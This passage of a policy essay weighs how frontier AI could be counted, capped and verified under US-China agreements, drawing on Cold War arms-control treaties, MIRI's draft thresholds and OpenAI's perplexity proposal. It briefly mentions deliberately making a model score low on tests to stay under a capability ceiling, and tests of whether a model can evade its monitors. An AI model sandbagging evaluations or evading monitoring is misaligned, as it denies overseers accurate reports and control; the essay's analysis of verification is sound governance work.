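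The most informative case would be a schedule that began while relations were good and still had cuts to make when they turned bad. If the cuts continued, the treaty was probably part of the reason. Such cases are rare. The INF, CFE and START I reductions were all complete or nearly complete before relations between Russia and the West broke down. The later suspensions and withdrawals show what happens to a ban or a ceiling when relations collapse, but little about what happens to a reduction still in progress.

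The Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to testing whether reductions continue when relations worsen. Russia finished destroying its stock three years after it seized Crimea, and the United States finished during the war in Ukraine. But this was a weak test, because neither government valued the weapons any longer. The Iran nuclear deal suggests that an agreement's survival depends on politics, since a change of president ended American participation even though Iran was keeping to the main limits.

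The opposite case would be two hostile governments that have a detailed schedule but have not changed their policies. The 1962 drafts and the Vienna troop talks seem to fit this description, and both failed. But those proposals also lacked an agreed baseline or agreed inspections, so their failure does not show that hostile governments would have rejected a well-designed plan.

A treaty may also improve the relations on which it depends. *Arms Control and Disarmament*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Gorbachev as saying that the arms race was "both a result of the Cold War and a cause", and that reducing arms was an important step towards ending the confrontation. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, writes that arms control "helped end the Cold War". A speaker in proceedings published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) calls the belief that agreements improve relations a fallacy. SALT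 partly supports that objection, because détente collapsed within months of the signing of SALT II. The INF Treaty fits Gorbachev's view better, because it came a year before his unilateral cuts and two years before the Berlin Wall fell, so it was not simply a product of the Cold War's end.

With Soviet records, historians could answer some of these questions, especially whether the military would have accepted a different timetable in 1983. They have interviews, memoirs and the files of former Warsaw Pact countries, but Savranskaya and Blanton report that the archives of the Soviet General Staff remain closed.

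## Whether frontier AI capability can be counted and cut in units

The treaties that produced large, inspected cuts all counted physical things, such as missiles, tanks and tons of chemical agent. A phased schedule for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would also need something to count, but AI capability has no obvious unit.

Developers build a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, thousands of specialised chips run large amounts of text and other data through a neural network and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the data well. The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used across both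 stages. The model's capability also depends on the data and the developer's methods. Better methods can produce the same capability with less training compute, an improvement researchers call algorithmic progress.

Negotiators could try to count chips, training compute, finished models or the models' scores on tests. A schedule like those of the Cold War would require each side to count what the other has, compare it with its own holdings, and confirm that whatever the other side destroys is permanently gone. The unit should also be worth about as much at the end of the schedule as at the start.

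| Unit | Can a rival count it? | Is it comparable? | Can its owner destroy it for good? | Does it keep its value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mostly, in large data centres | Roughly | Yes, if inspectors also watch the factories | No, because methods improve |
| Training compute | Only with records of how the chips ran | Yes | There is no stock to destroy | No, because methods improve |
| Trained models | No, because copies are easy to hide | Only by testing them | Not verifiably | Mostly, though running a model for longer can improve its results |
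| Test scores | Only with access to the model | If both sides use the same tests | There is no stock to destroy | Until models reach the top of the test |

### Chips and training compute

Chips are the closest equivalent to missiles as a unit that can be counted and cut. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power, and that a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. Inspectors could count the chips, watch a party destroy some of them, and monitor the factories for replacements.

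Because chips differ in computing power, negotiators would count them in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The conversion is only approximate because, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues point out in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), memory speed and the connections between chips also affect what a cluster can train. Two countries with the same number of H100-equivalents could therefore have quite different training capacity.

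Hidden chips are a more serious problem. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to open military data centres, and that smuggled chips may leave no formal records. Even a small hidden share could matter. Suppose a country declares a million H100-equivalents and hides another 10,000. If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly half an H100's top speed in low-precision arithmetic, the hidden chips could carry out a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 12 days. By 2025, only about 30 models had been trained with more compute than that.

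Destroying chips also does not necessarily make the largest models smaller. A training run that takes 100 days on a full set of chips takes 143 days on 70 percent of them. The country might avoid even that delay by running existing models for fewer customers and using the freed chips for training. If it had been using a fifth of its chips for training, it could lose 30 percent of the total and still train at full speed.

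A limit on training compute closes this gap, since it applies to the whole run regardless of how many chips or days the run takes. But inspectors would have to check what the chips had been used for. Daley warns that the inspectors could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, which facilities do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

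Outsiders have also had trouble estimating training compute without such access. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that this was far below outside estimates.

### Copied models and worn-out tests

A finished model is a set of computer files. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett argues that once other states know a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone, even if it has deleted them all. Training the model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Inspectors could watch a government erase its best model, as they watched missiles being destroyed under the INF Treaty,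 but this would prove very little about whether other copies remained.

Methods are even harder to give up, because engineers who have deleted their code still know how it worked. A schedule could prevent new models, but it could not reliably remove existing ones. It could reduce how much work those models do, since a country with half as many chips can run roughly half as many copies at once.

Test scores come closer to what rivals care about, but the best models soon approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4 in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93. A capability ceiling based on MMLU would have stopped distinguishing between the best models within a few years.

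The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index, which can keep rising after models reach the top score on any one test. However, the index is not precise enough to settle a close dispute over compliance. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the model complied with a ceiling of 155. Negotiators could use the index to set an equal ceiling but not an equal-percentage cut, because it has no natural zero and a 30 percent cut in a score therefore has no clear meaning.

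Testing also comes late, because by the time a model has a score, its developer has already trained it and may have copied it. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a compute limit as the main trigger for this reason, and because tests can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. A developer could also deliberately make a model score badly to stay under a ceiling.

### The thresholds in the 2025 draft agreement

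Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limits on both chips and training compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs. The description of the rules below also draws on MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

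| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring |
| Training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Cluster of chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

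The ban starts well below the compute used to train the leading models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so no developer could legally repeat either run. Scher and colleagues set the threshold this low for two main reasons. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a threshold that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low. They also expect methods to improve before any agreement takes effect, so a run of 10^24 FLOP would then produce a more capable model than it does now.

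Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have a cluster of that size. The limit therefore exempts most household and personal use. It also fits the compute thresholds fairly well. At 10^15 useful operations a second per chip, a hidden cluster of 16 chips could pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but it would need about two years to reach the 10^24 FLOP of a banned run.

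Distributed training could weaken this protection by linking many small clusters over the internet. If 100 clusters of 16 chips could work together without losing speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. Real connections would slow them down, but researchers are working to reduce that loss. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the number of chips allowed in them, and concedes that a lower chip limit would make inspection harder and more intrusive.

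The draft covers the transfer and destruction of chips, and uses START I as a model for gathering them where inspectors can check them. But it would let both countries keep their existing models. In the terms of the earlier treaties, it is largely a freeze on capability, enforced through very deep cuts in the size of new training runs.

### How long a cut in compute lasts

Developers learn to do more with a unit of training compute every year, whereas a warhead that Russia kept in 2001 was about as destructive as it had been when START I's cuts began.

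Suppose a country can use an amount of compute $C$ for its largest training run, and a treaty cuts this by a share $c$. The country has $(1-c)C$ left. If methods improve by a factor $g$ each year, then after $t$ years the remaining compute achieves as much as $(1-c)C\,g^t$ would have achieved at the start. The cut has been fully offset when this equals $C$, which happens after

$$t = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)}{\ln g}$$

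years. For a 30 percent cut with $g = 3$, that is $0.357/1.099 = 0.32$ years, or about four months.

Barnett cites estimates of $g$ ranging from 3 to 60. One estimation method, described by Epoch AI, compares models' capabilities with the compute that went into them and attributes whatever the compute does not explain to better software. The result is only as accurate as the compute figures. If outsiders have been overestimating the compute behind recent models, as McCandlish's disclosure suggests, they have probably been underestimating how much the software improved.

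| Cut in compute | Offset after, if g = 3 | If g = 10 | If g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9 months | 1.9 months | 1 month |
| 50% | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2 months |
| 90% | 2.1 years | 1 year | 6.7 months |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |

The last row corresponds to reducing the largest run from 10^26 FLOP to the draft agreement's limit of 10^24. Even at the slowest rate in the table, better methods would make up for that hundredfold cut in a little over four years.

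The pace of the old treaties would be far too slow. If methods improved threefold each year ($g = 3$), a unit of compute would provide 27 times as much effective compute after the INF Treaty's three years, and more than 2,000 times as much after START I's seven. The two sides would have to cut actual compute by two-thirds every year just to keep capability constant, and by 77 percent a year to reduce effective compute by 30 percent a year.

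Equal cuts might not keep the balance between rivals either. If side A's methods improve threefold a year and side B's only twofold, A's effective compute grows by a factor of 2.25 relative to B's in two years, even if both sides make the same percentage cuts on the same dates. The balance principle would then require negotiators to compare the two sides' research as well as their chips.

The formula probably overestimates how quickly a deep cut would wear off, because it assumes that research continues at the same speed with less compute. Researchers need chips for experiments, and some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of compute would slow research.

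The formula also leaves out the gains that "reasoning" models can make by using more computation on a question before answering it. With early models, using about 100 times as much computation typically raised the score on a hard mathematics test from roughly 20 to 80 percent, with no further training. A limit on training compute would not restrict this, but a cut in chips would at least limit how often a country could do it.

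### Revising the thresholds

Arms treaties also counted launchers as stand-ins for warheads, so a unit can be useful even if its value changes. Under SALT I, the number of American Minuteman warheads was due to nearly double over several years, whereas the value of a unit of compute would nearly double in seven months with $g = 3$.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a rough counterpart to START I's counting rules, in which an expert panel lowers the compute limit whenever a new model matches an older one's results with less compute. If a model needed only a third of the compute to do equally well, the panel might cut the limit to a third of its previous level. The panel would use test scores to help set the limit, but the limit itself would apply to compute.

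In MIRI's draft, a technical body would update the thresholds, and its director alone could make emergency changes lasting up to 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree. Each could therefore block a lower threshold by doing nothing, and the side with better methods would have a reason to do so. Daley thinks verifying training compute is defensible in the near term, because a large run needs visible amounts of chips and power, but does not expect compute to remain a good proxy permanently.

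### Restricting research as well

A more direct remedy is to slow the improvement in methods. The draft agreement would control or ban research that significantly raises general AI capability or sharply reduces the compute needed for it. The same rules would cover work on distributed training and more efficient AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions of this kind to hold back AI for more than a few months.

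Research is much harder to observe than a data centre. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an investigation of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from China. It found that developers had worked out around half of these methods using the computing capacity of fewer than eight H100 chips. A cluster of eight is half the size of the largest the draft would leave unmonitored, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small.

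Two facts make secret AI research less difficult to police. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so developers eventually have to test them on more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice. The number of people who can advance the frontier is also limited, plausibly to thousands or tens of thousands. Scher lists 28 ways to check on these people or discourage secret work, including interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, auditors stationed inside companies, and software that reviews code and reports only violations.

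Scher guesses that a ban would reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If progress in methods slowed in proportion, to a tenth of its earlier rate, an annual efficiency gain of 3 times would fall to about 1.12 times. Better methods would then take more than three years, instead of four months, to offset a 30 percent cut in compute. Both the guess and the assumption of proportional slowing are rough, but they show why restricting research might matter more than a somewhat deeper cut in chips.

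They would also require far more intrusive inspection. An inspector reading a laboratory's code might learn the methods a rival wants, whereas counting missiles does not teach an inspector how to build better ones. Software that reports only violations could reduce this exposure if both sides trusted it.

Automated research could defeat this approach. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. Governments can interview a few thousand scientists, but they would struggle to find copies of a research model running on hidden chips. Inspectors would have to check what legal models were working on as well as which new models developers were training.

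### OpenAI's proposal to cap perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a unit that takes some improvements in methods into account. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the piece of text that actually comes next, then over $N$ pieces its average loss is

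$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one-quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it one-half would have a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity reflects the results of pretraining, whatever mix of chips, data and methods produced them. If a developer found a way to pretrain the same model with a third of the compute, it could use the savings to train a better model under a fixed compute limit, but not under a cap based on perplexity. Perplexity has also remained informative while many tests have stopped being useful.

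Under Pachocki's plan, laboratories would adopt common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In arms control terms, this is an interim ceiling followed by a transition condition. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, endorsed the approach on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

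Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded on 4 December with Anthropic's figures and several objections. The main one is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what models can do. Faisal reports the comparison, in which the scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

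| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, scores rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet while loss stayed nearly the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining figures barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

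Kaplan also objects that a cap could push laboratories towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that laboratories could look for better ways to train while the cap was in place and be ready to move quickly once it loosened. The SALT I freeze on launchers similarly shifted the competition to warheads.

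Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models with publicly available weights, capability scores at a given perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as the best scores overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 percent. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months. Ivanov treats this slowdown as the most a cap could achieve, because developers would put more effort into other methods once pretraining stopped helping. He does not assume that the result applies to the leading private models. Even so, slowing progress by about half would be a large effect for a single limit.

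Comparing rival developers' models would also be difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI measured loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A common test text could fix this, but it would have to stay secret, because a developer could lower its model's loss on the text by training on it. An outside tester would therefore need access to each unreleased model.

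Kaplan supports sharing data on loss but would replace the single cap with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working in the laboratories would check the results. These measures would catch a model like o3 but give negotiators more to disagree about. They would have to decide whether a laboratory could proceed if it met two of the limits but not the third, and a rival that did well on a different pair would probably want a different rule.

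## Whether a pause in AI training would lock in the leader's advantage

A limit on AI training, however it was measured, would take effect while one country was ahead. The United States' best models are currently about half a year ahead of China's. Some critics say a pause would preserve this lead, because existing models would stay in use and nobody could legally train new ones to match them. Others say it would erode the lead, because followers can copy the leader's models, steal them, read its published methods or cheat.

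In September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down, opinion was divided on whether a pause would protect the leader's advantage or erode it. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the Chinese industry analyst Ma Jihua as saying that when you are ahead, "you want everyone else to slow down". US House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. The columnist Marc Thiessen likewise argues in *The AI danger that matters most* (2026) that a freeze would hand the advantage to Beijing.

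The American critics mostly imagine the United States pausing while China continues, and the Chinese critics mostly imagine every country pausing while the United States is ahead.

If both sides stopped, the pause would help whichever would otherwise have lost ground, as with nuclear freezes. Chinese commentators say their country is closing the gap, in which case a mutual pause would help the United States. Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, told an interviewer that a country that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because better AI helps build the next generation. If he is right, the United States would extend its lead without a pause, so a mutual pause would help China. Each side therefore has reason to expect to do better by continuing, which makes a pause hard to negotiate.

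### How far behind China is

The usual measure of the gap is the time since an American model first matched today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI calculates this with its capabilities index, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses its own tests. The results below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and British government tests of hacking ability that Clark (2026) quotes in *Import AI 465*.

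| Source | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall capability, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 overall, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 overall, June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 at hacking | About 4 months |
| Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 at hacking | 4 to 7 months, against 6 to 10 for open models in most of 2025 |

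The Beijing company Moonshot AI released a stronger model, Kimi K3, in July. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Chris McGuire instead puts China six to eight months behind in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), citing a joint British and American test in which K3 was about six months behind at hacking. Zvi Mowshowitz also guesses an overall gap of six months in *On Kimi K3*, but adds that AI now progresses more each month than it used to.

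Chinese newspapers tend to give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent. Such figures depend heavily on the choice of test. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9 percent. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 80.1.

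The gap may also widen soon. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months and names export controls among the causes.

### Three designs for a leader eight months ahead

| | Only the leader stops | Both stop where they are | Both accept a limit below the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in models | Closes, then reverses | Stays, apart from copying and cheating | Stays until better methods make up for the limit |
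| Gap in chips | Leader's stock is idle for frontier training | Both can stockpile | Both can stockpile, but extra chips don't allow a larger run |
| Gap in methods | Follower gains from larger experiments | Probably narrows if research continues | Increasingly decides who has the best new models |
| When the pause ends | Leader may restart from behind, with more chips | Side with more chips can leap furthest | Same, unless the limit rises in steps |

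If only the leader stops, the time the follower needs to catch up is

$$T = \frac{L}{r},$$

where $L$ is the lead in months and $r$ is the follower's speed as a share of its earlier speed. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might buy around six months, which fits a six-month lead and a follower that doesn't slow down. A longer guess of 10 to 14 months assumes that China would slow down without new American advances to study and copy. With an eight-month lead, that means $r$ is between 0.57 and 0.8.

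China would lose some help if the United States stopped training new models. McGuire says Chinese companies depend on American chips and on distillation, in which a developer sends a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But they could keep distilling the last American models as long as they had access to them, so their progress might not slow much until they had nearly caught up.

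A rival that stole the leader's model could catch up almost immediately. A pause would also make theft more worthwhile, because the stolen model would stay as good as anything the leader had, whereas in a race it would be out of date within months.

The country in second place would have no reason to stop once it caught up with the leader. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects it to catch up and keep going, and warns that researchers may move to countries that have not stopped. Amodei called the possibility that China would not slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal.

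### When both sides stop

If a pause bars each country from training anything better than its own best model, the follower has a lower limit than the leader. The Chinese objection applies most directly to this design. During the pause, the leader could also run more copies of its better models, for research as well as for business.

Distillation might narrow the gap without a large training run. Suppose the follower collects a million answers of 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) each, and trains a model that uses 50 billion of its weights for each token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so this needs

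$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{10} = 3 \times 10^{21}$$

Distillation can take less than a third of the FLOP at which MIRI's draft agreement would require any approval. But it replaces only part of the training process. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is closer to the American frontier in the later stages of training than in pretraining, and a pause would leave the pretraining gap in place.

A common limit below the frontier, as in MIRI's draft, begins with the same eight-month gap because both countries keep their existing models, but it sets the same ceiling on new models for both. At the slowest estimated rate, better methods would offset the draft's hundredfold cut in about 4.2 years. By then the leader's old models would give it no advantage, and its extra chips would not let it train a larger model. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up the American technological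 lead.

However, the draft's restrictions on research would stretch the 4.2 years to about 42 if methods improved only a tenth as fast. A ban on research makes the pause safer but also prolongs the follower's disadvantage, so the Chinese objection is stronger against the full draft than against a limit on training alone.

Third countries might end the arrangement long before then. Scher and colleagues expect that, without global enforcement, the next closest developer would catch up with the United States and China, probably in a couple of years.

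### Chips that pile up during a pause

A pause in training does not stop anyone from buying chips. Suppose both sides keep buying for two years while methods improve threefold a year.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the start | 100 | 20 |
| Chips after two years | 200 | 60 |
| Growth in chips | 2 times | 3 times |
| Gain from better methods | 9 times | 9 times |
| Possible jump in effective training compute | 18 times | 27 times |

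The leader's advantage in chips falls from 5:1 to about 3.3:1, but the leader can still train the largest model on the first day after the pause. Both sides could also make two years of progress in a single training run, without having tested any of the models in between. Each side has a reason to hoard chips throughout the pause because it expects this.

Export controls could make the stockpile favor the leader, whose advantage would grow to 6.7 to 1 if the controls held the follower to 30 chips. Amodei's proposal combined a slowdown with tighter American controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on distillation. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Amodei may be sincere about safety, but Chinese critics have good reason to say that his proposal would protect the American lead.

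A stockpile of chips would lose value with age, since chips wear out and newer ones outperform them. Governments could also limit chip purchases, or raise the training limit gradually. Raising it from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP by a factor of three at a time would take five steps, the last smaller than the others. At each step, a country with more chips than it needed for the permitted run could finish that run sooner but could not train a larger model.

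Large stocks of chips would also make it easier to break out of the agreement. Scher and colleagues accept this risk to keep existing AI services running. They write that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

### Deciding when a limit should end

Few proposals for limiting AI explain how the limit would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies this for a compute limit like MIRI's, assuming that the United States leads China by about seven months. He rates possible conditions for relaxing the limit:

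| Condition | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves national sovereignty | Has precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

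A fixed date is simple, but developers who expect the limit to expire can use the time to prepare for a burst of training. Progress in safety is the most relevant condition and the hardest to define. Finke's compromise is a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions need the signatories' approval. If the signatories can't agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

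This gives each major signatory considerable power over how the pause ends. A country that expected to come out ahead once training resumed could reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend the pause. That country would probably be the leader, because it would have large stocks of idle chips.

Finke would also let a signatory withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. He chose that period with an outsider building a new frontier data centre in mind, since the fastest construction so far took about four months. A signatory with idle chips would not have to build anything. Under MIRI's terms, withdrawal takes 12 months, and the departing state must help put its large chip clusters out of use. These terms would protect the other signatories better, but a government that had decided to race would have little reason to cooperate.

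### What the most even design would cost

The common limit comes closest to favouring neither side, if it rises in small steps and research continues under some restrictions. The United States could not use its larger stock of chips for larger training runs, and would eventually lose its lead in models. China would work with weaker models for several years while American companies kept using better ones, and would give up the chance to overtake them in that time.

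Sharing computing clusters and models could reduce China's disadvantage under a pause. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests offering countries that join its proposed agreement supervised use of members' computing clusters for beneficial work. An agreement could also give Chinese users equal access to the retained American models, though this would make those models easier to distill.

Chinese officials have called for wider access but not for a pause. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, answered the September proposals by calling for "open and inclusive development" of AI. On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology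 back.

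## Ordering transparency and restraint in proposed AI agreements

Even if the United States and China agreed on a training limit, they would still have to decide whether to open their data centres before or after the limit took effect. Proposals for AI agreements usually describe the finished rules in more detail than the steps towards them. MIRI's draft agreement is a partial exception, because one of its appendices sets out a possible order for those steps.

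### Disclosure before limits

In that appendix, Scher and colleagues describe six stages that start with the two leading countries and gradually bring in others. They call this "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation" and give no dates.

1. The two leaders jointly promise to avoid certain uses of AI. They also promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals or elections. Both countries begin tracking chips and research, and share limited figures.
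2. Senior officials open secure channels. Once a year, each government confidentially describes its most consequential AI systems to the other, including what they can do, what hardware they run on, and where its data centres are. It keeps weights and algorithms to itself. It also gives notice before very large training runs and releases.
3. The two governments negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to check how chips are being used.
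4. The limits take effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) safely.
6. They put the solutions into practice.

The two rivals exchange promises and information in the first three stages, and all the restraint on training comes in the fourth. The last two stages involve no new exchange between them.

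| Stage | What each side gives | Can it take this back? | Who is better placed if the process stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promises about uses, rough figures on chips | The promises, but not the figures | Neither by much |
| 2 | Locations and capacities of data centres, notice of large runs | It can stop giving notice, but its rival keeps the information | Probably the United States |
| 3 | Access for trial inspections | No | Whichever side learned more from the trials |
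| 4 | Large training runs, and continuous access to its chips | The runs, but not what inspectors have seen | The side with more chips, which can restart on a larger scale |

I think the second stage would disadvantage China more than the United States because outsiders can already follow much American data-centre construction from company announcements. China also has chips it was not supposed to get. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. An honest Chinese baseline declaration would help American officials work out how many had arrived and where they were, and the United States could then tighten its export controls without breaking any promise it had made so far.

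If the talks failed after the third stage, China would have opened its data centres without getting any limit on American training. Khrushchev objected to inspection before disarmament for the same reason. The United States could reply, as it did then, that it cannot accept a limit it has no way to check.

Preparation also takes time. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about three years to negotiate and nearly two more to enter into force. If the first three stages lasted three years and training methods became three times as efficient each year, a training run at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would then achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP does today.

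### Registering the largest clusters first

The fourth stage has its own timetable, in which governments bring the largest chip clusters under monitoring first. The deadlines closely follow how quickly a cluster could complete a banned run.

| Size of cluster in H100-equivalents | Deadline for monitoring | Time a cluster of this size needs for a banned run |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
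| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

A cluster between two of these sizes could still break the limit before its deadline. One with 5,000 chips could finish a banned run in about 2.3 days, which allows four runs before day 10. Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk by having each government locate its clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the agreement begins. On the first day, domestic and international staff would go to the major data centres to stop anyone from removing chips.

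The draft has a weaker procedure for suspected hidden sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only after the agreement's Executive Council approved the visit by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. In 2008 North Korea had a similar right to refuse visits to undeclared sites, so the other governments could not check its declaration.

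The limits would be easy to reverse as long as the chips existed. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that their draft does not require. Each country could install a switch that lets its rival permanently disable its chips, or the two could move important clusters to third countries that could seize them if either withdrew. Either option would make cheating less attractive, but it would also give a rival or a third country power over services hospitals and banks might depend on.

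### Restraint before the tools are ready

Some people who work on AI policy expect governments to act only in an emergency. They compare it to the Cuban Missile Crisis, which lasted 13 days, and doubt that there would be time for three stages of preparation. They would therefore reverse the order:

1. The American government spends two to four weeks working out an initial deal, while American companies sign a voluntary charter and check one another's compliance.
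2. An interim deal restricts the largest data centres for about three months. Its purpose is to stop anyone from training a model capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors.
3. Governments use the three months to develop better verification and negotiate a lasting agreement that includes other countries.

During the interim deal, governments would rely on what they already trust, including spies, satellites, export records and ordinary inspections. Supporters of this order argue that officials in a crisis would not trust a new cryptographic system. They also expect a deal to attract far more money and talent. Fewer than 100 people now work seriously and full-time on monitoring frontier AI, and supporters think the number could grow a hundredfold or more.

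Each side would mainly give up three months of its largest training runs, which it could resume at any time. Neither would have to hand over a yearly account of its AI systems first. However, American developers would probably reach self-improvement before Chinese ones, so the restriction would affect them first. If Chinese developers kept working at their previous speed, three months could halve a six-month American lead. China would then be better placed if the interim deal expired with nothing to replace it, unless American companies had used the time to stockpile chips.

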